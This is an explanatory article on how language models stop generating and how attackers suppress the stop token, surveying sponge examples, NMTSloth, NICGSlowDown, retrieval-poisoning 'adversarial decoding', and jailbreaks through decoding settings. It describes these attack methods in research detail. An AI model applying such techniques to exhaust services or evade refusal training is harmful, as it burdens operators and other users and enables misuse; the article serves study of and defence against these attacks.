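# Adversarial decoding: making a language model write without end by suppressing its stop token

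## How a language model writes and stops

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation, and a few special markers that readers normally don't see. One of these markers, the stop token, signals to the surrounding software that the output is over. Stop-token suppression makes it impossible or very unlikely for the model to produce this token, so the model keeps writing until something outside it cuts it off.

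Suppose a person asks a chat model for the capital of France. The model writes "Paris", a full stop and then the stop token, and the software delivers the answer. If someone has banned the stop token, the model cannot end its turn, even though the answer is complete and the stop token is the most likely next token. The software keeps selecting other tokens, which might produce a line break, a remark about the Seine, an offer of further help, and then more text. This is one kind of adversarial decoding. Researchers use that phrase in several senses; here it means tampering with the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text.

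### The generation loop

A model does not compose an answer and then print it. It produces one token at a time, in a loop.

1. The software gives the model the text so far: any standing instructions, the user's question, and whatever the model has already written.
2. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so each step yields about 262,000 logits. The stop token gets a logit like any other.
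3. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The decoding procedure picks one token on the basis of those probabilities.
5. The software appends that token to the text and goes back to the first step.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the softmax with an adjustable number *t*, the temperature. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of token *i* is

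$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two properties of the formula matter later. An exponential is never zero, so every token with a finite logit keeps some probability at every step, and that includes the stop token. And because the probabilities add up to one, tokens compete: whatever one loses, the others gain.

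In an invented example, the only candidates after "Paris." are the stop token with a logit of 5, a line break with 3, and the word "It" with 2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to 63%, 23% and 14%, while lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to roughly 98%, 2% and a fraction of a percent. The model computes the same logits each time, but the change in decoding alters the chance that the answer ends where it should.

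There are several common ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Setting the temperature to zero in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has this effect. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an 11% token comes up about one time in nine. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*. In the example above, a *p* of 0.9 keeps the stop token and the line break, discards "It", and raises the stop token's share to 88%. The number of tokens kept changes at each step, from one when the next word is obvious to a thousand or so when many words would do. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling to exclude the tens of thousands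 of very unlikely tokens in the tail. Each has a negligible probability, but together they turn up often enough in plain sampling to disrupt the text.

In the middle of a sentence, the stop token is usually so improbable that top-k and nucleus sampling discard it, making its probability exactly zero for that step. Ordinary decoding therefore already rules out the stop token for much of a response. This is harmless because the token becomes a candidate again once the text reaches a plausible end.

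### Stopping is a prediction

The generation loop has no separate check for whether the text is finished. Developers place a stop token at the end of training documents, and the model learns to predict it in the same way that it learns to predict a comma. When they later train the model on conversations, they put a marker at the end of each turn, and the model learns where a reply usually ends. The model assigns a probability to stopping, which the decoding procedure can follow or override. The search method also affects when the text ends. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and favours the most probable whole. When the search tracked 64 or more candidates, the two larger versions of the model tended to stop straight after the prompt.

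*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post, tested a small chat version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) on 60 prompts and recorded the probability of the end-of-turn token at every step. In almost every response, the probability stayed near zero for the first several tokens, remained flat, and then jumped. In a few responses, the model kept writing after the jump. Told to end the conversation immediately, it wrote "Okay, fine." and gave the end-of-turn token a probability of 61.3%, but the random draw picked a line break instead. The stop probability fell back to zero, and the model wrote another sentence. In another response, the end-of-turn token had a probability of 77.3% but wasn't drawn, and the model wrote 29 more tokens. Greedy decoding would have stopped at both points. These results come from one person's test of one small model, but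 the mechanism follows from the generation loop, because each appended token becomes part of the text that the model must continue. A missed stop can therefore add a sentence or more before the next good opportunity to stop.

The same author also tested the opposite change, adding 50 to the end-of-turn token's logit at the first step. The model then ended its reply before writing a word, which it otherwise almost never did. Training on five examples in which a request for silence got an empty reply raised the probability of stopping immediately on such requests to 86%, and ten examples raised it above 99%. Adjusting the logits or briefly retraining a model can therefore greatly change how likely it is to stop.

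Many models have several stop tokens. Meta's prompt format guide, *Llama 3.1*, lists three for that model family. One ends a text, and only the base models, which have not had chat training, produce it. Another ends a turn, when the model has finished responding to the user. The third ends a message in which the model has called a tool, such as a calculator, and will continue once it receives the result. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes two stop tokens. The base models end with an end-of-sequence token and the chat models with an end-of-turn token, and anyone who trains either kind further has to add the matching token to the training examples. OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has one token that ends a message and another that signals the software to stop generating. Names also change between versions. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces a new end-of-turn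 marker, and separate markers that open and close the model's reasoning.

Because end tokens vary, anyone who wants to suppress stopping must find every token that the software accepts as an end. The software must also recognize all of a model's end tokens for the model to stop properly.

According to *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from Forgather, a toolkit for training and converting models, the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library compares the newest token with a list of end tokens after every step. The output ends if the token is on the list and otherwise continues, even if the text sounds finished. If a configuration file names no end token, the function skips this check and the model writes until it reaches the maximum length.

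Users have run into this by accident. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Techinix described in *Not stopping after first generation* a Llama 3 chat model that answered in the right format and then kept writing. It wrote an apology for a mistake and a correction, thanks to itself for the correction, a request for the next text, an announcement that it was waiting, a joke about a stalemate, and more than one goodbye. It produced the end-of-turn token between each of these remarks, but the software had not listed that token as an end, so it treated the output so far as text to continue. Another user had solved the same problem by passing the missing end tokens to the generation function.

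Techinix's model could still predict the end of a response. A response can run on because the stop token never appears or because the software ignores it, and the resulting text may differ. If the token never appears, the model has to extend a turn that should be over. If the software ignores the token, the model continues from text in which a turn has visibly closed, and opening a new turn is a natural continuation.

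### Limits outside the model

Several other things can end a response, and none of them depends on the model predicting an ending.

The most important is the token limit, the maximum number of tokens that the software will generate for one response. vLLM sets it to 16 by default, and users raise it as needed. In one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the limit covers both the visible answer and the hidden reasoning that some models write first, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*.

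The context window is the maximum amount of text, prompt and output combined, that a model can work with at once. It is 128,000 tokens for most Gemma 3 models and 32,000 for the one-billion-parameter version. The limit reflects both how the developers trained the model and how much memory they expect it to use. The Gemma Team found that its models handled 128,000 tokens but degraded rapidly beyond that. A longer prompt leaves less room for the response.

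Stop strings are ordinary pieces of text, such as "END", that a developer picks in advance. The software searches the output for them during generation and halts when it finds one. This check doesn't depend on the stop token, so it still works when that token is banned, provided the model writes the string. Time-outs halt generation after a set number of seconds, whatever the model is writing. vLLM can also end the output when a pattern of tokens repeats a given number of times, but an operator has to turn this on.

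Providers report why a response ended. OpenAI's interface returns "stop" for a natural end or a match with a stop string, and "length" when the output reaches its token limit. Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, *Stop reasons and fallback*, distinguishes between natural ends, stop strings, token limits and full context windows. A "length" ending does not prove that anything is wrong, since a good answer can also exceed its limit. But a model with no usable stop token will end that way every time unless it reaches another limit first.

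"Without end" therefore means "until one of these limits applies". A model that cannot stop writes 1,000 tokens if that is the limit. If the only limit is the context window, one of the larger Gemma 3 models could write nearly 128,000 tokens in reply to a one-line question. The maximum length of a single response is known in advance, but the total is harder to bound when a program automatically requests more each time a response is cut off. Anthropic publishes sample code that does this for long answers and stops after three requests by default.

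### Who controls what

How a person might keep a model from stopping depends on which parts of the loop that person can reach.

A person who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, controls every part of how it writes and stops. They can edit the logits, choose the decoding method, change the list of end tokens, remove the limits, or retrain the model. Much of this takes no programming. For example, vLLM has one setting that continues generation after the stop token appears and another that blocks the stop token until the output reaches a minimum length. Whoever does this usually also pays for the computer, which matters a good deal in judging who is harmed.

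An API lets a company's programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers, and it gives the customer a short list of settings. Most of them can only shorten a response or change its style. Stop strings can only add endings, and a token limit can be raised only as far as the provider allows. The exception is logit bias, which OpenAI's API offers for some models. The customer names a token and a number between -100 and 100, and the software adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. OpenAI's documentation says that values at the bottom of the range should ban the token. A sample response on the same page shows that end markers are ranked together with words. After "Hello!", the most likely next token was "How", and the second most likely was an end marker, with a probability of about 0.002%.

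OpenAI warns that support for these settings varies between models, especially the newer reasoning models, and some providers have been withdrawing them. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's models no longer support temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. An API customer in 2026 may well have less influence over decoding than one in 2023.

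A person typing into a chat window controls only the input, not the logits, the list of end tokens or the limits. But the model computes its logits from the input, so the wording of a prompt can change the probability of stopping, sometimes enormously. In *The Silence of the LLaMbs*, a small Gemma 2 model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of about one in seven billion at the start of a reply. A prompt demanding completely empty output raised that to 3.3%, more than a hundred million times higher, but the model still wrote a line break instead of stopping. An attacker who controls only the prompt needs wording that keeps the probability low at every point where the response might otherwise end.

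## Text that did not end and the first attacks that exploited it, 2019 to 2023

Researchers first studied non-termination as a defect. In 2019 and 2020, common decoding methods often produced text that repeated itself or ran on to the length limit, and the earliest papers tried to explain and fix this. Later attacks relied on the same mechanism.

### Loops

Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced nucleus sampling, measured how often a language model repeated itself. They had the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. The rate was 73.66% for greedy decoding, 28.94% for beam search with 16 candidates, and 0.36% for nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which was close to the 0.28% for human-written text.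 In one example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely. This was true for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including phrases picked at random. Because probabilities add up to one, as the repeated phrase approaches certainty, the probability of every alternative, including the stop token, falls toward zero. Greedy decoding then cannot leave the loop, whereas random sampling occasionally does.

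They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would fix this. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing often uses words that a model rates as fairly improbable, and text that always follows the most probable path does not resemble it. Others later attributed more of the problem to the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training text, and greatly reduced the loops by limiting the model's attention to repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read documents, still treats endless repetition as a practical problem with no single root cause and no direct fix.

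A model can repeat itself and then stop, or continue indefinitely without repeating anything, so looping is not quite the same as never ending. Because the GPT-2 experiment had a limit of 200 tokens, it could not show how many of its loops would have ended on their own.

### The probability of never stopping

Some simple mathematics shows when a text must end. Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model produces the stop token at step *t*, given that it has not done so before. The probability of getting past that step is $1-h_t$, so the probability of still writing after *n* steps is

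$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

In a real model, $h_t$ depends on the words written so far, so the product describes one possible text. The important factors are easier to see if $h_t$ follows a fixed schedule.

Suppose first that it is a constant *h*. Then $S_n=(1-h)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, and the text is certain to end. The expected length is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each step:

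$$1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{h}$$

With a stop probability of 1% at every step, texts average 100 tokens, counting the stop token itself, and fewer than 1% get past 500. At 0.1%, the average is 1,000 tokens and about 61% get past 500. Making the stop token ten times less likely therefore makes the text ten times longer on average. The text still ends eventually, but that can be too late to matter in practice. If the stop probability stayed at one in seven billion, where the small Gemma 2 model put it at the start of a reply, the average reply would be seven billion tokens long.

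Now suppose that the stop probability falls as the text goes on, with $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$. It is one quarter at the first step, one ninth at the second, one sixteenth at the third. Each factor of the product can be rewritten:

$$1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}$$

When these factors are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

$$S_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+2}{2}=\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{2}$$

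A text may never end even if the stop token has a positive probability at every step. Suppose the probability of stopping at step $t$, given that the text has not already ended, is $h_t=1/(t+1)^2$. Then about 45% of texts end by the tenth step, another 5% end later, and half never end. In general, a text is certain to end if the sum $h_1+h_2+h_3+\cdots$ grows without limit, but some texts go on forever if the sum is finite and no single $h_t$ equals one. With $h_t=1/(t+1)$, the probability that a text has not ended after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, so every text ends, but the expected length is infinite.

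Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a large class of models cannot behave like the second case when the decoder samples from the full vocabulary. If the numbers inside the network stay within fixed bounds, as they do in many common designs, the logits do too, so the stop probability can never drop below some positive floor $\xi$. Therefore $S_n\le(1-\xi)^n$, which goes to zero.

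Decoding can break this guarantee. If the stop token has a probability of 10% at every step but always ranks third, sampling from the full vocabulary gives an average length of ten tokens. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 excludes the stop token at every step, so $h_t=0$, every factor of the product is one, and the text never ends.

Welleck and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They built a network that always ranks the stop token last. The network gives infinite text a probability of zero, but any decoding method that discards even the least likely token makes it write forever with probability one. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling all discard tokens, so all four can fail in this way. They called such a decoding method inconsistent with the model, because it can produce endless text, which has zero probability under the model.

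The theorem shows only that a bad case exists, and that case, a network built to rank its stop token last, is unusual. So the researchers also measured how often ordinary models failed to stop. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on Wikipedia text. They counted any continuation of 1,500 tokens or more, over ten times the length of the longest training sequence, as non-terminating. Under greedy decoding, the simpler network failed to stop in about 12% of cases and the other, an LSTM, in about 1.5%. Sampling from the full vocabulary always ended. Top-k and nucleus sampling both failed to stop in some cases, but rarely. The highest rate was 0.13%, at a nucleus threshold of 0.2, which is far lower than people normally use.

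GPT-2 did much worse. After further training on Wikipedia articles, the 117-million-parameter version reached the 500-token limit on 37.91% of prompts under greedy decoding. Reaching 500 tokens is weaker evidence of endless text than reaching 1,500, but far fewer of the reference texts ran to 500.

### Models built to stop

In one fix, Welleck and colleagues modified top-k and nucleus sampling so that the stop token always remains a candidate, however low it ranks. The text is then certain to end, but it can take a long time, which could explain why a few runs still passed 1,500 tokens. The fix does not help greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token.

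They therefore also changed the model. Their self-terminating model computes the stop probability separately from the other tokens. At each step *s* it produces a number $a_s$ that cannot exceed $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant chosen in advance, and the stop probability is

$$h_t = 1-\prod_{s=1}^{t}a_s \;\ge\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Each step multiplies in another number below one, so $h_t$ can only rise, and it approaches one. Once it passes one half, the stop token is more likely than any other token, and even greedy decoding must choose it. The lower bound reaches one half after roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. That is about 280 steps for $\varepsilon=0.0025$, 690 for 0.001 and 69,000 for 0.00001, so the guarantee is useful at realistic text lengths only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

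With $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the self-terminating GPT-2 cut the rate of non-termination from 37.91% to zero. It also predicted text less well, with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rising from 20.92 to 27.25.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, argued that a language model's stop probability should be able to fall as well as rise. For example, a sentence might end after "I am a boy" or continue with "and you are a girl". The stop probability should be high after "boy" and then fall sharply if the sentence goes on, because the middle of a clause is a bad place to stop. The small Gemma 3 model in the previous section followed this pattern whenever random sampling did not pick its end-of-turn token. A self-terminating model whose stop probability can only rise has to either keep that probability low at the first good stopping point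 or carry a high one into the middle of the next clause.

Their version keeps the rising floor and drops the requirement that the probability itself must rise:

$$h_t=(1-\lambda_t)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)+\lambda_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is a number between zero and one that the model computes at each step. When it is near one, the model is almost certain to stop, and when it is near zero, the stop probability drops to the floor. Since the floor rises towards one, the text must still end.

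This removed most of the cost in prediction. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the non-monotonic GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, against 20.72 for the ordinary model. The effect on stopping was less impressive. Choi and colleagues counted continuations that ran past 1,000 tokens, averaged over ten training runs:

| Decoding method | Ordinary GPT-2 | Self-terminating | Non-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
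| Top-k, *k* = 2 or 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.2 | 25% | 73% | 21% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.4 | 14% | 55% | 10% |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 5% | 29% | 3% |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 3% | 15% | 1% |

The self-terminating model did far worse than the ordinary one. This mostly reflects the setting, rather than contradicting the 2020 result, because at this $\varepsilon$ the guarantee takes effect only after tens of thousands of steps, and GPT-2 can handle just 1,024 tokens. With nucleus sampling, the non-monotonic model beat the ordinary one by a few points, but results varied by five to ten points between training runs, so the advantage is uncertain. Under greedy decoding, the non-monotonic model scored 23% and the ordinary one 27%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 lowered the non-monotonic model's score to 7% but raised its perplexity to 21.63, so some trade-off between predicting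 well and stopping on time remained.

The formula also shows how much of the problem lay in decoding. At $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the floor on the stop probability is enough to ensure that fewer than 1% of texts would still be running after 1,000 steps of sampling from the full vocabulary. With greedy decoding, 23% were, because a stop probability of a few per cent has no effect unless the stop token is the most probable token.

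### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues looked for inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Their attack targeted availability, meaning whether a system responds in reasonable time, while most earlier attacks on machine learning had tried to extract secrets or cause wrong answers. The group knew of no earlier denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

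They kept the size of the input fixed and varied its content. Their main tool for language models was a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much computation each one takes, combines and alters the ones that take the most, and repeats. An attacker who has the model's parameters can score the inputs by the estimated number of operations, and one who doesn't can time the responses instead.

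The search therefore maximised energy use or response time, with no term for the stop token. It found strange strings of characters that break into more tokens than ordinary words do, which gives the model more to read. Even random strings took more computation than normal text. Some inputs also led to much longer outputs, and longer inputs and outputs together made the computation grow faster than either alone. On language models, the best sponge examples raised energy use by a factor of 26 and response time by a factor of up to 30.

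Energy use rose only 1% to 3% on image classifiers. A classifier processes an image of fixed size in one pass and gives one answer, so there is no generation loop to prolong. The gap between the two results is good evidence that variable length was the main weakness, though it does not show how much of the effect came from longer output and how much from more input tokens.

The group also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about its internals. With inputs of 50 characters, they raised the response time from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. The factor is so large mainly because the starting value was tiny, so six seconds for one short request is a better measure of the burden. The search needed many attempts, and the experiments and tests together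 took around 200,000 queries. Inputs that had worked often lost their effect when sent again, probably because the service had stored the answers. The group reported the problem to Microsoft.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that this kind of search also slows down as the attack improves, because the target takes longer to answer and so each measurement takes longer. Later researchers moved the same idea from inputs to the model itself, by poisoning its training data or editing its parameters. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), researchers have since applied it to spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses and save energy when few neurons fire.

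### One changed character or token

Two papers from 2022 explicitly targeted the stop token. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) began with a normal sentence and looked for the smallest change that would keep a translation program writing. The programs they studied usually had output limits far above the length of a normal translation, so the output could grow very long before the limit stopped it.

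Their search tries to make the following quantity small:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{stop}}+p_i^{o_i}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of the stop token at step *i* of the translation, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token that the program chose there. Reducing the first term lowers the stop probabilities $h_t$, which brings each factor $1-h_t$ of the survival product closer to one. The stop probability at each step also depends on the tokens before it, and if those stay the same, the ending tends to stay where it was. Reducing the second term pushes the program toward different tokens, after which the usual ending may never come up.

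The search first uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect *f*, to find the most influential token. It then generates variants of the sentence by inserting a character into that token, replacing it with another token, or swapping in a word that keeps the grammatical structure. Finally, it runs every variant through the translator and keeps the one with the longest output. The attacker can repeat these steps to make a second or third change. Because the search uses gradients, the attacker must have the model's parameters.

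Chen and colleagues tested three public translators on 1,000 sentences each. The table gives the average increase in response time on an ordinary processor after a single change:

| Translator | Output limit (tokens) | Character inserted | Token replaced | Structure kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| Google T5 | 200 | 191% | 352% | 86% |
| AllenAI WMT14 | 200 | 27% | 49% | 86% |

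The paper's headline range, 85% to 3,153%, drops the decimals and leaves out the two weakest results, 27% and 49%. Most of the spread comes from one translator, Helsinki-NLP, which also had the highest output limit. The limit caps how much an attack can lengthen the output. A translation that normally takes 40 tokens can become at most five times as long if the program cuts it off at 200. T5's output grew by 328.94% with two tokens replaced and by the same amount with three, as expected if the outputs had already hit the limit. The limit does not explain all the differences, since AllenAI's translator had the same limit as T5 but its output was much harder to lengthen.

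In one case, adding a single letter to a German sentence raised a popular translator's response time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Such a letter looks like a typo, but the paper's claim that its changes are unnoticeable is weaker for replaced tokens, which had the largest effects. In one of the paper's examples, a greeting replaces a pronoun, which any reader would notice.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran four existing methods for provoking wrong translations. None increased the number of generated tokens by more than 20%, so a search for translation errors rarely finds the inputs that cause endless output. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) later extended Chen and colleagues' method from translators to large language models.

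### Images that lengthen their captions

Earlier in 2022, the same five researchers had applied the idea to programs that describe pictures. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that alters the pixels of the input image in a faint pattern. Pixels suit a gradient search better than words do, because a pixel's brightness can shift by a tiny amount in whichever direction lengthens the caption, while a letter is either there or not.

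The part of the objective that concerns stopping is

$$L_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(l_i^{\text{stop}}-\sum_k p_i^k\,l_i^k\right)$$

where $l_i^k$ is the logit of token *k* at step *i* and $p_i^k$ its probability. The expression measures how far the stop token's logit stands above the average logit, weighted by probability. Pushing it down has the same effect on the pixels as pushing down the logarithm of the stop probability, because the two have the same gradient if the weights are held fixed. A second term does the same to the tokens that the program chose, again to move the caption onto a new path, and a third penalises changes to the image that exceed a set size. The search adjusts the pixels up to 1,000 times.

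Chen and colleagues tested the attack on four captioning models and two collections of photographs. They capped captions at 60 tokens because the longest in the training data had 53. In the best case, the altered images increased the number of generated tokens by 483.86%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as an increase in response time, but the detailed results show that response time rose by at most about 203% on an ordinary processor and about 300% on a graphics processor. Since the cap was 60, a nearly sixfold increase means that normal captions averaged only about ten tokens and that the attack had little room to make them any longer.

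The captions also matched human descriptions much less closely, with agreement scores falling by 69% to 100%, depending on the model and the kind of change allowed. The altered photograph may look normal to a person, but anyone who reads the caption will notice that something is wrong.

Like the attack on translators, this one requires the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an image made for one model would also work on another. Such transfer became much more important once attackers turned to chat models, many of which run only on their owners' servers and have limits of thousands of tokens.

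## What adversarial decoding means and how it differs from a jailbreak

Researchers have used "adversarial decoding" for several techniques, and the best-known ones do not keep a model writing. In some, a decoder composes text meant to fool another system. In others, an attacker varies a model's decoding settings until the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Suppressing the stop token also interferes with decoding, but researchers usually call it something else and class it as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service slow, costly or unavailable.

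### Decoders that write adversarial text

*ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of machine-written statements for hate-speech detection, contains an early use of the phrase "adversarial decoding". Its method, ALICE, is designed to generate statements that existing detectors misclassify. ALICE runs beam search on a language model but ranks the candidates by a weighted combination of two scores: the text's probability under the language model, which keeps it coherent, and a detector's score for a chosen label. The label is the opposite of the prompt's, so the search steers a toxic prompt towards continuations that the detector rates as benign, and vice versa.

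*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026, first posted in 2024) uses the phrase for a more general method. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get a document into the collection they search. The method writes a short document that the chatbot will retrieve for a class of questions and that will bias its answers. A helper model proposes ten next tokens for each of ten drafts. The program scores the 100 longer drafts, keeps the best ten, and repeats until the document is 30 tokens long. One score measures readability. The others depend on the purpose and can measure similarity to the target questions, the likelihood of a harmful reply, or the chance of passing a safety filter.

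The readability score is the main advance. An earlier beam-search attack, BEAST, produced text that looked statistically normal but read as gibberish. A filter based on GPT-4o's readability ratings caught 81.8% of the documents BEAST generated to poison a chatbot's search results, and none of those generated by Zhang and colleagues' method. For jailbreak prompts, the filter caught 45% of BEAST's and 15% of theirs.

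In both projects, the attacker controls the decoder of a helper model, and the system under attack runs normally. The attack's success does not depend on whether that system stops on time.

### Settings that turn a refusal into an answer

Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked the target model's own decoder. Their method, Generation Exploitation, sends a harmful request to a chat model under 49 different decoding settings. These are 20 temperatures, 9 values of *k* for top-k sampling and 20 thresholds for nucleus sampling, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which reused the setup. The attacker draws eight answers under each setting, 392 in all. A scoring model picks the most promising answer, and a second model judges whether it is harmful. On a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, Huang and colleagues reported success on 89% of requests,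 compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that searches for a string of text to add to the request.

That comparison is unfair, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability *p*. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* independent tries is

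$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% for five tries, 39% for 49, and 98% for 392. Huang and colleagues scored GCG on a single answer per request and their own method on the best of 392, so the gap between 31% and 89% does not show which attack is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 answers under each of the 49 settings. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under every setting except those with the highest temperatures. But the chance that at least one of the 49 answers was harmful rose as the temperature, *k* or the nucleus threshold increased.

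An invented example shows how both can be true. At a low temperature, a model might always comply with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight. At a high temperature, it might comply with each of the ten 20% of the time. Both average 20%, but with 49 tries per request, the attacker still succeeds on only two requests at the low temperature and on practically all ten at the high one. The settings helped the attacker by making the answers more varied, which helps only with many tries.

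Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to the smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88%, although with a different judge. The 83% overstates the danger because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

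The label "Adv-Decoding" comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They were looking for the parts of a model that make it refuse, and needed to measure how safe the model was after they removed some of those parts. For the Adv-Decoding score, they sampled five answers to each of 100 harmful instructions at a temperature of 1, and counted a success for each instruction that got at least one harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful if a word search found no recognisable refusal phrase in it.

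Despite its name, the score has little to do with decoding. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. The test differs from ordinary use mainly in allowing five tries and leaving out both the standing instructions and the markers that normally surround a user's message. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) computed the score with and without the markers. The ordinary Llama 2 chat model scored 0.6% with them and 27% without. A single try without the markers succeeded 16% of the time, so most of the increase came from the missing markers. Llama 3 scored about 5% either way.

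### Usual names for stop-token suppression

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that make AI systems slow or expensive to run in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. They call these latency attacks and list the other names in use: energy-latency, sponge, slowdown and efficiency-degradation attacks, and resource-consumption denial of service. "Adversarial decoding" is not on the list, and no paper appears to use it as a fixed name for suppressing the stop token.

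The usual names overlap but aren't synonyms. A sponge attack may target an image classifier, which has no stop token. "Energy-latency" refers to the resources the attack wastes. Some papers call a prompt non-halting if the model never produces its stop token in reply. "Over-generation", the term in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), covers any output that is far too long, even one that eventually ends, such as a translation that stops after running to five times its normal length.

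"Adversarial decoding" describes stop-token suppression best when someone bans the token in the decoder. The phrase fits less well when a prompt or a change to the model's parameters lowers the token's probability, because the decoder is then working as intended.

### Stop-token suppression and jailbreaks compared

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG on a small Llama 2 chat model, changing only GCG's objective. Depending on the objective, the resulting prompts made the model swear, reveal its hidden instructions, promise a customer a refund, end the conversation immediately, or write thousands of tokens without stopping. They argued that research had focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and they treated denial of service as a separate category.

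The table compares the two kinds of attack. Its categories of attacker goals come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| | Stop-token suppression | Harmful-content jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Long output, whatever it contains | Content that the developer trained the model to refuse |
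| Access | A prompt, decoder settings or the model's parameters | The same |
| Measure of success | Tokens, time or energy | A judge's verdict on the answer |
| Who is hurt | The operator and other users of the service | Anyone the content helps to harm |
| NIST category | Availability breakdown | Misuse enablement |
| Main defence | Limits on length and computing time | Refusal training and content filters |

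The forms of access are the same, but the decoder gives more control over length than over content. Banning every stop token prevents the model from ending its own response, whereas the reruns on Llama 2 show that no decoder setting guarantees a harmful answer. Vassilev and colleagues include temperature and logit bias in what they call query access, the ability to send requests to a model. Some attacks don't need those settings. For example, *ThinkTrap*, an attack on commercial models, requires only the ability to send prompts.

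Measuring success also works differently. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which uses the newer name "resource consumption attack", defines the attacker's objective as the expected length of a response under a token limit *B*. In terms of $S_n$, the probability that the model is still writing after *n* tokens, that length is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_B]=\sum_{n=0}^{B-1}S_n$$

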